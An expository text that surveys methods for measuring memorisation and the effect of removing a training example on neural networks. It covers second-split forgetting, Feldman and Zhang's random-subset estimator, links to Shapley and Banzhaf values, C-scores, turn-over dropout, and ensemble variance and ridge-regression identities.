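One way to learn what affects drift is to follow the second phase epoch by epoch (an epoch is one pass through the data). Researchers tracked forgetting before they applied the idea to a holdout set. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) counted how often networks lose a correct prediction during one ordinary training run. Across five seeds, networks never forgot 91.7% of MNIST training images once they had learned them, compared with 31.3% for CIFAR-10.

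*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* applies the idea to new data. It splits a training set into two random halves and trains a network on the first until the network classifies every example in that half correctly. Training then continues on the second half, usually at the same learning rate. The forgetting time of a first-half example is the epoch in this second phase after which the network never again predicts the example's recorded label. This measure uses the label and ignores confidence, whereas the divergence in holdout retraining does the reverse. Forgetting time also depends on predictions throughout the second phase, not only at its start and end.

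Mislabelled examples stand out clearly in holdout retraining. When 10% of the labels in each half of CIFAR-10 were changed to a random wrong class, the network quickly forgot the wrong labels during the second phase but never forgot a large share of the correct ones. Forgetting time ranks a random mislabelled picture as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one 94% of the time, compared with 74% for the time the network took to learn each picture in the first phase. In a test on film reviews, the sentences that a language model forgot first included "Lacks depth", which was labelled "positive".

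In the paper's own figures, forgetting time beats the alternatives on only one of the five image datasets, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, although the paper presents it as better on all five. On CIFAR-10, average confidence in the label during the first phase did slightly better (95%), and on CIFAR-100, average accuracy during the first phase beat forgetting time by 90% to 87%. Combining the ranks for learning time and forgetting time gave the best or joint-best result on all five datasets. The second phase therefore adds information but does not clearly replace the first.

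Rare examples behave differently from mislabelled ones. The researchers grouped CIFAR-100 into 20 broad classes, each with five subgroups that ranged from 500 pictures down to about 31. Networks took longer to learn pictures from small subgroups, but subgroup size had little to do with how soon they forgot them. The test is less demanding than the subgroup sizes suggest, because a random split puts about 15 members of even the smallest subgroup into the second half, where they can support the old prediction. The researchers also built artificial data in which a rare group has only one or a few members, and there the network forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly.

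Their mathematical analysis explains the difference. Each training step on the new data changes the prediction for an old example in proportion to how many features that example shares with the new data. A mislabelled dress shares its features with every dress in the holdout set, so training on those dresses pushes its prediction towards "dress". An isolated picture shares almost no features with the new data, so its prediction changes only through noise, as with example B in the linear model. After unlimited training the classifier forgets both kinds, and its prediction for the isolated picture becomes close to a coin toss.

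Forgetting is therefore fastest where new data contradict the old label, and rarity alone does not cause it to be fast. The researchers confirmed this with a variation on the artificial data in which members of rare groups had the wrong labels. The network forgot those examples about as slowly as correctly labelled rare ones, and generally did not reverse its predictions during the experiment, because the second phase contained too few similar examples for it to learn the right label. The researchers report this only for artificial data, but the same logic should apply to photographs. A mislabelled photograph of a strange garment could pass as stable because nothing in the holdout set resembles it.

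A correct label can also conflict with the new data. When the researchers trained a network to separate horses from aeroplanes, it quickly forgot horses against blue backgrounds and aeroplanes against green ones, apparently because it had learned to rely on the background. The dress-like shirt is a similar case, whether or not its label is right, because the Fashion-MNIST test set contains 1,000 dresses and fine-tuning on them pushes the model towards classifying the shirt as a dress. A garment unlike any other might have an equally high memorisation score but drift much less.

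These results carry over to holdout retraining only in part. Carlini and colleagues use a lower learning rate, and with very low rates forgetting time could hardly distinguish any examples, because few predictions flipped. A divergence between probabilities can still rank examples whose predicted label stays the same, so it may detect a rare picture's slow loss of confidence that forgetting time misses. How much it detects depends on the size of those shifts relative to noise. Forgetting times themselves were fairly stable at ordinary learning rates, with a correlation of 0.81 between seeds and 0.63 between architectures. (These are Pearson correlations, which compare the values themselves instead of their ranks.)

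### Traces that outlast the prediction

A network can stop predicting an example's label and still carry evidence of having trained on it. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) measures that evidence with privacy attacks such as membership inference, which predicts from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. The paper counts an example as forgotten if, after $k$ further training steps, an attack's success has dropped to a chosen level, such as the 50% accuracy of random guessing.

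Their experiments train two models, only one of which sees a small set of added examples, and then continue training both on the same data without those examples. The difference between the two models shows how much of the examples' effect remains after the further training. This design comes closer to measuring removal than holdout retraining does, because it includes a model that never saw the examples.

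The effect faded slowly. On ImageNet, one model trained on a single batch that contained the added examples ten times. The attack's precision (the share of its positive guesses that are correct) took ten more epochs, or about 50,000 steps, to fall to roughly 65%. In speech recognition, the researchers inserted artificial phrases 20 times each and then removed them. After 10,000 further steps, the phrases were about 330 times harder to guess from the model, and after another 40,000 they were only slightly easier to guess than phrases it had never seen.

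Models were slower to forget examples that were repeated or hard. Jagielski and colleagues define hard examples as test images with a high loss under a fully trained model. These results are compatible with the rapid forgetting of mislabelled pictures because the two experiments measure different things. New data can quickly reverse a model's prediction on an example while the model remains distinguishable from one that never trained on it. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) draws the same distinction: networks easily lose their correct predictions on memorised examples, yet attackers can still detect those examples more readily than typical ones.

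The learning rate affects these traces too. In the ImageNet experiments, the learning rate dropped tenfold at epoch 60, and the models forgot examples added just before the drop much more slowly than examples added just after it. Updates made before the drop used ten times the learning rate of the later updates that might undo them. Holdout retraining is designed to create similar conditions, since the model learns the example at a normal rate and is then fine-tuned at a lower one.

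In some cases the trace never disappears. Jagielski and colleagues constructed a clustering problem in which one unusual point determines how the algorithm divides the data, and adding more data does not change the division. They also trained a simple classifier on Fashion-MNIST with a fixed batch order. An attacker who knew the order and the full training set could repeat the training with and without an example, and still detected it with 97% accuracy after 95 epochs. Random batch order hides such traces from an attacker who does not know the order. The researchers also prove a limit, for the simple task of estimating an average from randomly drawn data, on how distinguishable two training runs can remain if they start with different examples. The limit shrinks in proportion to $1/k$ and is higher for more unusual examples.

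Forgetting is also rarely a smooth decline. Daga and Ramu fine-tuned two network architectures on the retinal scans and on photographs of 200 bird species, and checked every training image after each epoch. Unlike in holdout retraining, the images stayed in the training data throughout. Only 0.1 to 0.8% of images showed a steady decline, in which the network learned the image and then lost it for good. The networks later relearned many of the other images they forgot. When Daga and Ramu fitted a forgetting rate to each image, the rates had rank correlations of only 0.37 to 0.59 between runs that used the same data and architecture. On the scans, the correlation between the two architectures was 0.30. If predictions fluctuate in the same way during a holdout phase, stopping an epoch earlier or later could change an individual example's score considerably. Averaging the outputs from several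 late epochs would be a precaution that takes little extra compute.

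## Estimating removal effects by training on random subsets

Averaging the outputs of several late epochs can make a drift score more stable, but they all still come from a network that trained on the example. The removal effect depends on networks that never trained on it, and the sure way to get these is to train them from scratch. Doing this separately for each example takes far too much computation. Feldman and Zhang reduced the computation by training a few thousand networks, each on a random part of the dataset, and using all of them to estimate the memorisation score of every example.

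### The cost of leaving out one example at a time

A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so the share of right answers over $r$ training runs has a standard error of at most $0.5/\sqrt{r}$. Reducing it to 0.1 can take 25 runs, and those runs are useful only for the one example they leave out. The number of runs needed for $n$ examples therefore grows as $n/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard error. For 50,000 images and a $\sigma$ of 0.1, this means training 1.25 million networks. The network that Feldman and Zhang used for CIFAR-100 took about four hours to train on one graphics processor, so training all of them on that processor would take about 570 years.

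With fewer runs, the noise is larger than the effect. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, measured how much each of 20 CIFAR-10 images, five of them mislabelled, contributed to a network's accuracy on held-out data. They repeated the leave-one-out calculation with five different seeds. The average rank correlation between the resulting rankings was about 0.001, so the ranking from one run did not help predict the ranking from another. The effect of one image on overall accuracy is hard to measure because it is so small.

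The same problem probably explains why Carlini and colleagues found no significant change in any MNIST test prediction after leaving out single training images. Feldman and Zhang's method found 35 pairs of a training image and a test image in MNIST with an influence of at least 0.15, and they take the earlier result as confirmation that direct removal cannot find such pairs with a feasible amount of computation.

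A rough calculation supports them. Suppose that removing a training image lowers the chance of a correct answer on some test image from 95% to 80%. A researcher who already knows which pair to test would need about 75 networks trained with the image and 75 without it to detect that drop in four experiments out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. MNIST has 600 million possible pairs of training and test images, so searching all of them requires a much stricter significance level and still more networks. The 35 pairs also involve at most 35 of the 60,000 training images, so a random removal of 1,000 images would include, on average, at most about 0.6 of them.

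### One set of models for every example

The subset estimator works as follows:

1. Draw $t$ random subsets of the training set, each with $m$ of the $n$ examples.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. For each training example, take the share of in-models that predict its label correctly and subtract the same share for the out-models. This is the estimated memorisation score.
4. For each pair of a training example and a test example, make the same subtraction with the predictions for the test example. This is the estimated influence.

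If $h_k$ is the model trained on subset $I_k$, and $\Pr_k$ stands for a share of the $t$ models, the third step is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{mem}}_m(i) = \Pr_k[h_k(x_i) = y_i \mid i \in I_k] - \Pr_k[h_k(x_i) = y_i \mid i \notin I_k].$$

Training on random subsets takes fewer networks than direct removal because each network is an in-model for some examples and an out-model for all the others. For example, a training set of four pictures has six possible pairs. If we train one network on each pair, we can compare three networks that saw a given picture with three that didn't, and the same six networks serve for all four pictures. Direct removal would need 15 networks for comparisons of the same size: three trained on all four pictures, and three more for each picture left out.

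The in-models and out-models for a picture also differ in the other pictures they trained on. This adds noise but no bias, because the rest of each subset is random whether or not the picture is included. Each in-model doesn't need to be matched with an out-model trained on the same other pictures, because the difference between two averages equals the average of the differences.

Removing an example from a subset of $m$ leaves $m - 1$, but the out-models in the procedure train on $m$ examples. In their proof, Feldman and Zhang handle this small mismatch by training half of the models on subsets of size $m$ and half on subsets of size $m - 1$. In practice, they train all the models on subsets of size $m$, since a difference of one example among tens of thousands hardly matters. This doubles the number of useful models.

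They prove that the expected squared error of each estimate is at most

$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}, \qquad p = \min\left(\frac{m}{n},\, 1 - \frac{m}{n}\right).$$

The first two terms cover the sampling error in the two shares. The last covers the case in which an example has very few in-models or very few out-models, and it vanishes quickly as $t$ grows. The number of examples, $n$, affects the bound only through the ratio $m/n$, so scoring 50,000 examples takes no more models than scoring 500, as long as each subset holds the same fraction of the data.

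For MNIST and CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on 70% subsets. A given picture then has about 2,800 in-models and 1,200 out-models. Suppose that 98% of the in-models and 25% of the out-models get it right. The score is 0.98 − 0.25 = 0.73, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.98 \times 0.02}{2800} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{1200}} \approx 0.013.$$

The bound allows an error of about 0.035, whereas the standard error would be at most 0.017, reached when both shares are one half. The bound is loose partly because the proof splits the models into two halves, and partly because it assumes only half the expected number of in-models and out-models within those halves.

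Nearly all of the error in the example comes from the out-models, which are fewer and less consistent. Larger subsets would bring each model closer to one trained on the full data, but they would leave fewer out-models. With 90% subsets, only 400 of the 4,000 models would be out-models for a given picture, and the standard error would rise to 0.022. Feldman and Zhang chose 70% as a rough compromise.

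Direct removal at the same precision would need about 1,200 networks for each picture, or 60 million in all. The subset estimator needs far fewer, but training them still takes a lot of compute. At the reported training times, 4,000 CIFAR-100 networks would take up to 16,000 processor-hours. The 2,000 ImageNet networks took roughly 50 hours each on eight processors, or 800,000 processor-hours in total.

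### Forests and the jackknife

Statisticians had reused models in this way for decades. In bagging, each model in an ensemble trains on a bootstrap sample, which consists of $n$ random draws with replacement from the training set. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the examples. A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees, usually trained this way. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) describes the "out-of-bag" estimate, in which each example's label is predicted using only the trees whose samples left it out. The average error of these predictions over all examples estimates the forest's error on new data. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) points out that this requires training only one ensemble, while $K$-fold cross-validation requires training $K$.

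The out-of-bag estimate uses only the out-models. The jackknife is a closer precedent for the full subtraction. It estimates the standard error of a statistic by recomputing the statistic $n$ times, leaving out a different observation each time. For a random forest, this would require growing $n$ new forests. Bradley Efron's jackknife-after-bootstrap, from 1992, uses the existing trees instead. *Confidence Intervals for the Generalisation Error of Random Forests* (2022) notes that Efron's method agrees exactly with the full jackknife if the forest contains every possible tree.

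Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, write the effect of example $i$ on a prediction as the average over the trees that lack $i$, minus the average over all trees. This is the subset estimator's influence in another form. The average over all models is a mixture of in-models and out-models, so Efron's difference equals the influence multiplied by the share of in-models, with the sign reversed. In the worked example, all 4,000 networks together are right 76.1% of the time. The out-models are right 25% of the time, which is 51.1 points less, and 51.1 is 70% of 73. (In bootstrap samples an example can also appear more than once, a complication that subsets drawn without replacement avoid.)

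Efron wanted a single number, the standard error of a prediction, so his method squares these differences and sums them over all examples. Feldman and Zhang keep the differences separate. Noise in the individual differences cancels out in an average but not in a sum of squares, which matters for influence estimates too. Wager and colleagues show that the uncorrected method needs a number of bootstrap samples proportional to $n^{1.5}$ to make this noise negligible, and that a correction reduces this to a number proportional to $n$. In one test with 500 bootstrap samples, the uncorrected variance estimate was about twice what it should have been.

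### What the estimates found in 2020

Selecting the largest of many noisy estimates causes a similar bias, since some of those just above a threshold are there only because of noise. Feldman and Zhang had hundreds of millions of influence estimates. They looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25. To set the threshold for influence, they ran the whole procedure on CIFAR-100 twice, with 2,000 networks each time. At a threshold of 0.15, the two runs selected 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each set was also in the other.

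| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Test images with only one influential training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

The 35 MNIST pairs cannot be due to chance. With 4,000 networks, an influence of 0.15 is nearly nine times the largest possible standard error, which is too large to expect by chance even among 600 million pairs.

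Most of the test images in the table depend on a single training image. Feldman's argument about rare subpopulations predicts this, because when a subpopulation has only one member in the training set, the model has no other example of it to learn from. Pairs with influence above 0.4 fit the argument less well, since they are nearly always near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session, which are accidents of data collection. In the more than 80% of pairs with influence below 0.4, the two images usually look very similar but come from different sources.

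Feldman and Zhang also checked the CIFAR-100 pairs by training 100 networks on the full dataset and 100 with all the pairs' training images removed. Removing the images lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. The influence estimates had therefore identified the predictions that depended on those training images, though removing them as a group can't confirm the size of any single effect.

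The evidence that memorised images are useful in general is weaker. About 32% of ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. This gap is smaller than one might expect, since a random set consists mostly of easy images that the network can do without. One likely reason is that the high-scoring set includes mislabelled images as well as atypical ones, and removing mislabelled images should do no harm.

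The figures come from networks of that time, and Feldman and Zhang say they did not use the most accurate ones available, which would have taken too much computation to train thousands of times. Their ImageNet network reached about 73% accuracy when trained on all the data. Since the mean memorisation score equals the gap between training and test accuracy, a network that does better on new images while still fitting its training set has a lower mean score.

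Differences in accuracy also seem to explain most of the variation in the estimates between architectures. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang compared the estimates from ResNet50 with those from three other convolutional networks, ResNet18, Inception and DenseNet. The sets of memorised images overlapped strongly, and the estimates differed more between architectures whose accuracies differed more. Two independent sets of ResNet50 runs gave almost the same memorisation scores. The scores were this stable because each was based on thousands of models. By contrast, Kwok and colleagues saw large shifts in rank when they averaged difficulty scores over five runs.

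### Why retraining only the last layer fails

Training whole networks takes most of the computation, so Feldman and Zhang tried retraining only the final layer. They trained one ResNet50 on all of CIFAR-100 and kept the output of its second-to-last layer as a fixed description of each image. They then trained 4,000 new final layers on these descriptions, each using a random 70% of the images. This was 720 times faster, and the final layer has more than 200,000 weights, in principle enough to memorise a good deal.

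Retraining only the final layer revealed almost no memorisation. Only 38 images had a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when the whole network was retrained each time. The new final layers reached 75.8% test accuracy, practically the same as the network trained on all the data (75.9%), while full networks trained on 70% of the data reached only 72.3%. This suggests that the supposed out-models still benefited from every image, because the layers below had trained on all of them. Those layers already represented each memorised image similarly to others of its class, so a new final layer classified it correctly without training on it.

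The shortcut also made the influence estimates worse. It produced 457 pairs above the 0.15 threshold, and in most of them the two images were not visibly similar. As in holdout retraining, the weights retained the effects of training on the omitted examples.

### What changes when the training set is a random subset

The subset estimator estimates a slightly different quantity from the memorisation score. This quantity is the average removal effect over training sets of size $m$, and a smaller set contains fewer similar examples to compensate for the one removed.

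The difference is largest for examples with one or two near-duplicates in the training set. Suppose a picture has one near-duplicate. Networks classify the picture correctly 98% of the time if they train on it, 90% if they train on the near-duplicate but not the picture, and 10% if they train on neither. Removing the picture from the full set leaves the near-duplicate, so the exact score is 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08. When each network trains on a random 70% of the data, 30% of the out-models also train without the near-duplicate. The out-models' average accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.66, so the estimated score is 0.98 − 0.66 = 0.32. If the picture has three such near-duplicates, fewer than 3% of the out-models train on none of them, and the two scores nearly agree.

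The smoothed score gives the wrong answer to someone who wants to know what deleting one picture would do. Someone looking for small groups of unusual pictures may still prefer it, because removing one member of a group changes little while the others remain in the training set. The same effect slightly weakens Feldman and Zhang's reply on MNIST. They found their 35 pairs with training sets of 42,000 images, and some of the influences could be smaller if only one image were removed from the full 60,000.

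Smaller training sets also make the networks less accurate. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from about 76% with all the data to 72.3% with 70% of it. If the networks fit their training images almost perfectly, this drop raises the mean memorisation score from about 0.24 to about 0.28. *Understanding Random Forests* similarly warns that forests are usually less accurate when their trees are trained on bootstrap samples instead of the full data.

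Feldman and Zhang justify the smoothing partly by linking it to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are training examples, and the payoff $U(S)$ is the probability that a model trained on the set $S$ gets a chosen example right. They argue that at $m = n/2$ their estimate is close to the Shapley value, because a random subset of a large dataset nearly always contains about half of it.

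This seems to describe a different rule, the Banzhaf value. Wang and Jia define both the Banzhaf and Shapley values as averages of the gain $U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)$ over sets $S$ that do not contain $i$. The Banzhaf value weights every subset equally, so it mostly reflects sets of about half the data. The Shapley value averages within each set size first, then weights every size equally.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values can differ greatly when training examples are interchangeable. Suppose that training on any one of ten pictures is enough for a network to get a certain test picture right, and that without them it always fails. The Shapley value divides the credit equally, giving each picture 0.1. Under the Banzhaf value, a picture matters only if the other nine are absent, which is true of one in 512 subsets of those nine, so its value is about 0.002. With subsets containing 70% of the training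 data, the estimate falls to about 0.00002, and the exact effect of removing one picture from the full training set is zero. The subset estimator therefore behaves like the Banzhaf value at $m = n/2$, and raising $m$ moves it further from the Shapley value.

Wang and Jia prove that no other way of drawing the subsets removes the mismatch. In the family of rules that includes the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out, only the Banzhaf value equals a plain difference between the in-model and out-model averages. Their estimator includes each example in a subset with probability one half, then subtracts the averages as Feldman and Zhang do. The number of training runs needed to estimate all $n$ values within a fixed error grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In the experiment where leave-one-out rankings had a correlation of 0.001 between seeds, the correlation was 0.038 for Shapley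 values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values. This is good evidence that Banzhaf rankings are stable, but they can still differ from the ranking by exact removal effect.

### Keeping only the out-models

The in-model share is close to 1 for most examples, so most of the information comes from the out-models. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, built a score from the out-models alone. For each example, they estimate the probability that a model trained on $k$ other examples predicts the recorded label. This probability as a function of $k$ is the example's consistency profile, and its average over all values of $k$ is the consistency score, or C-score. The method amounts to an out-of-bag estimate for a single example, repeated at many training set sizes.

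A typical photograph of a chair gets a high score because even a small sample contains similar chairs. An iron throne has few similar images and may stay hard to classify even with nearly all of the data. In CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the lowest-ranked images included probable labelling errors, images that are easy to confuse with another class, and unusual examples of a class, such as a burning forest or a fallen bottle. For some of them, the probability of the recorded label was below chance even when networks trained on 90% of the data. More data can lower this probability for an ambiguous image, because the network learns more firmly a general pattern that points to another label.

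Computing every profile directly for CIFAR-10 would require training more than 2 trillion networks. Jiang and colleagues instead trained 2,000 networks at each of nine subset sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data, and used each network to score all the images it had not trained on. Using several sizes helps to separate examples, because most CIFAR-10 images score near 1 with large subsets, while the hard images bunch together at the bottom with small ones. The single size whose ranking came closest to that of the average over all sizes was 10% for MNIST, 30% for CIFAR-10 and 40 to 50% for CIFAR-100, so harder datasets seem to need larger subsets. For ImageNet they had enough compute for only one size and chose 70%. At that size, the C-score is exactly the quantity that Feldman and Zhang subtract.

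In the worked example, the out-model share is 0.25, so one minus that share is 0.75, close to the memorisation score of 0.73. These two values differ more when the networks fail to fit an example. If 40% of in-models and 5% of out-models predict the given label of a mislabelled picture, its memorisation score is only 0.35, but its C-score of 0.05 still indicates that it is highly irregular. The C-score can also be computed for test images, which have no memorisation score because every model is an out-model for them.

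Jiang and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.91 between C-scores from four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, which they say may be because the networks are not very different. They consider ensemble agreement and holdout retraining conceptually similar to their own estimates, but note that ensemble agreement mixes architectures and ignores labels, and that holdout retraining starts from a network already trained on the examples.

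### Measuring the effect in loss

Some tasks have no right or wrong answers to count. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to look at three handwritten digits and predict their sum. They made high digits rare, with 9 the rarest, and replaced the difference in accuracy by a difference in loss:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{loss}(x_i) \mid i \notin I] - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{loss}(x_i) \mid i \in I].$$

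A positive score again means that training on the example improves the prediction for it. They trained 100 networks, each on a random 80% of the 40,000 examples, and scored the examples that contain a 9. The mean score was 2.41, with a standard deviation of 7.54, and the highest was 80.38. The loss is the squared error of the predicted sum, so a score of 80 corresponds to missing the sum by about nine, as a network would if it treated the 9 as a 0.

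This version loses the guarantees of the original. The original error bound requires a limit on the variance, which is at most 0.25 for a yes-or-no outcome, but a squared error can be very large. With 100 networks each trained on 80% of the data, each example also has only about 20 out-models, so one or two very bad predictions can dominate its average. The large gap between the mean and the maximum makes it plausible that some of these examples are memorised, but the ranking of the highest scores is much less certain.

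### In-models and out-models inside one network

Kobayashi, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance*, showed how to get both kinds of model from a single training run. Their method, turn-over dropout, gives each training example its own random half of the units and uses that half every time the example comes up, whereas ordinary dropout picks new units to switch off at each training step. The other half is therefore never updated on that example. After training, the network serves as an in-model when run with only the example's own half, and as an out-model when run with only the other half. The estimated influence is the out-model's loss minus the in-model's loss. When both losses are measured on the example itself, this difference is a memorisation score.

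Each estimate takes two forward passes and no retraining. The masks don't have to be stored, because a random seed can regenerate them. For the language model BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues estimated the influence of 10,000 training examples on one prediction in 35 seconds, while a method based on influence functions had taken 10 minutes.

They have some evidence that the untouched half behaves like an out-model. They tracked the loss on training examples during training, using each example's own half and then the other half. The loss fell as usual with the example's own half but stayed close to the loss on test examples with the other, as it should if that half had not fitted the training examples.

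Turn-over dropout lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.0% to 88.3% when it was trained on 5,000 film-review sentences, but by only 0.3 points with 20,000. For an image network on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 86.2%, and adding ordinary dropout brought it back up to 91.3%. Kobayashi and colleagues found that training was unstable when they masked every layer, so in the image network they masked only the layers after the eleventh. The early layers therefore trained on every example. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that these layers learn only general image statistics and that excluded examples have little influence through them. Given how completely the last-layer shortcut failed, this needs checking for each network.

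The half that skips an example may also depend on it indirectly, through a subtler leak. This half shares units with the halves that other examples use, and when those examples are trained on, the shared units adjust to neighbouring units that did train on the skipped example. The comparison is also noisy because it uses only one in-model and one out-model, and the two halves differ in much more than their exposure to a single example. In their main experiments, Kobayashi and colleagues judge the estimates by how useful they are and do not compare them with the results of retraining.

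Liu, Lin and Jaggi (2021), in *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation*, applied the masks to all layers. They used the masked network only to compute memorisation scores, so its lower accuracy mattered less to them. When they gave 20,000 MNIST images random labels, those images scored higher than the correctly labelled ones, as they should under any reasonable memorisation score. On CIFAR-10 they used the scores to pick an easy subset and a difficult subset of equal size. Training on the difficult images substantially improved accuracy on the easy ones, but training on the easy images did little for accuracy on the difficult ones. The scores evidently separate common patterns from rarer ones, but a measure of difficulty that did not estimate the effect of removal might do the same.

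## Why disagreement between models can predict the effect of removal

Ensemble agreement can predict the removal effect even though, unlike the subset estimator, it does not compare in-models with out-models. The explanation depends on why the models differ. If they trained on different subsets, the removal effect itself causes part of their disagreement. If they all trained on the same data, the explanation relies on results from linear regression and Bayesian statistics that hold only approximately for deep networks.

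### Ensembles trained on random subsets

Suppose that each member of an ensemble trains on a given picture with probability $q$. In-models get its label right with probability $p_{\text{in}}$, and out-models with probability $p_{\text{out}}$. Give each member a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong. By the law of total variance, the variance of these ones and zeros is the average variance within the two groups plus the variance between their means:

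$$\mathrm{Var} = \underbrace{q\,p_{\text{in}}(1-p_{\text{in}}) + (1-q)\,p_{\text{out}}(1-p_{\text{out}})}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{q(1-q)\,(p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{out}})^2}_{\text{between groups}}.$$

The difference in the last term is the memorisation score, as the subset estimator measures it. The variance therefore contains a term equal to $q(1-q)$ times the squared score.

The picture that illustrated the subset estimator had rates of 0.98 for in-models and 0.25 for out-models, with $q = 0.7$. Its variance is 0.070 within the groups plus 0.112 between them, or 0.182, so more than half of the disagreement comes from the difference between in-models and out-models. If every member had trained on the picture, the between-group term would be zero and the variance would be 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02.

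With two labels, fully confident models and a large ensemble, the ensemble agreement score equals this variance multiplied by 2 ln 2, which is 0.25 here. With more labels, models that are wrong can also disagree with one another, which raises the score but does not change the variance of correctness.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, lists variance in correctness across models as a diagnostic of memorisation. Some made-up cases, again with $q = 0.7$, show when using it this way is reasonable.

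| In-models right | Out-models right | Memorisation score | Within groups | Between groups | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| 98% | 25% | 0.73 | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.182 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 40% | 5% | 0.35 | 0.182 | 0.026 | 0.208 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |

The last picture has the highest variance even though training on it makes no difference, because models guess at it whether or not they have seen it. The mislabelled picture in the fourth row has nearly the same variance as a perfectly memorised one, although most in-models fail to fit it.

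Both errors disappear if in-models always get the picture right. The memorisation score $m$ is then $1 - p_{\text{out}}$, and the total variance simplifies to $(1-q)m\,[1-(1-q)m]$. If each member trains on at least half of the data, the variance increases with $m$, so both rank the examples identically. With smaller subsets, the ranking can reverse among examples with the highest memorisation scores. For example, if each member trains on 30% of the data, a picture with a score of 0.71 has a variance of 0.25, while a picture with a score of 1 has a variance of 0.21.

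The condition is realistic for many networks, since Feldman and Zhang put the usual training accuracy of deep networks at 95 to 100%. This is the best justification for ensemble agreement, but it holds only for ensembles with enough out-models. With ten members that each train on 70% of the data, a picture has three out-models on average, and about one picture in 35 has none. A researcher who has recorded the subsets also has little reason to use the variance, because they can calculate the memorisation score from the same models by subtraction, without the confusion in the last two rows.

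### Error times variance in linear regression

An ensemble whose members all trained on the example has no between-group term. Its disagreement can still be informative, and linear regression shows why. The model predicts $f_i = x_i^\top\theta$ for an example with features $x_i$ and label $y_i$, where $\theta$ is the vector of weights. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i \tfrac12 (y_i - x_i^\top\theta)^2 + \tfrac{\delta}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

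where $\delta$ sets the penalty on large weights. Let $H = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top + \delta I$, which is the curvature of this objective. The best weights satisfy $H\theta = \sum_i x_i y_i$. Removing example $i$ takes $x_i x_i^\top$ away from $H$ and $x_i y_i$ away from the right-hand side, so the new weights $\theta^{\setminus i}$ satisfy

$$H^{\setminus i}\theta^{\setminus i} = H\theta - x_i y_i = H^{\setminus i}\theta + x_i (x_i^\top\theta - y_i).$$

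Solving for the change in weights and multiplying by $x_i$ gives the change in the prediction for the removed example:

$$f_i(\theta^{\setminus i}) - f_i(\theta) = v_i^{\setminus i}\, e_i, \qquad v_i^{\setminus i} = x_i^\top (H^{\setminus i})^{-1} x_i, \qquad e_i = f_i(\theta) - y_i.$$

Here $e_i$ is the error of the model trained on the example, and $v_i^{\setminus i}$ is the prediction variance of the model trained without it. The formula is exact. *The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) dates it to the 1970s.

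The term "variance" here comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian model starts with a probability distribution over possible weights, called the prior, and updates it with the data to get the posterior. For ridge regression with noise of variance 1, the posterior is a normal distribution centred on the ridge solution. The variance of a prediction is its spread across models drawn from that posterior, so an ensemble of such models would disagree most about the examples with the highest prediction variance.

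Suppose nine of ten training examples are identical and have a single feature, while the tenth has a feature of its own. All the labels are 1 and the penalty is 0.1. The trained weight is 9/9.1 = 0.989 for the group of nine and 1/1.1 = 0.909 for the lone example. In a second version of the data, one of the nine has the label −1 instead, which lowers the group's weight to 7/9.1 = 0.769.

| Example removed | Prediction before | Prediction after | Size of change | Size of error before | Prediction variance before |
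|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical member of the nine | 0.989 | 0.988 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.110 |
| Member with the flipped label | 0.769 | 0.988 | 0.218 | 1.769 | 0.110 |
| Lone example | 0.909 | 0 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.909 |

Prediction variance identifies the lone example but not the flipped label, because in linear regression it depends only on the features, not the labels. The error identifies the flipped label but is low for the lone example. Only the product of the two identifies both. For the lone example, the variance after removal is 10, and multiplying it by the error of 0.091 gives the correct change of 0.909.

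In this example, no score computed from outputs alone could find the flipped label, because the nine examples have identical features and so every model gives them identical predictions. This case is extreme, but ensemble agreement has the same weakness.

### The Memory-Perturbation Equation

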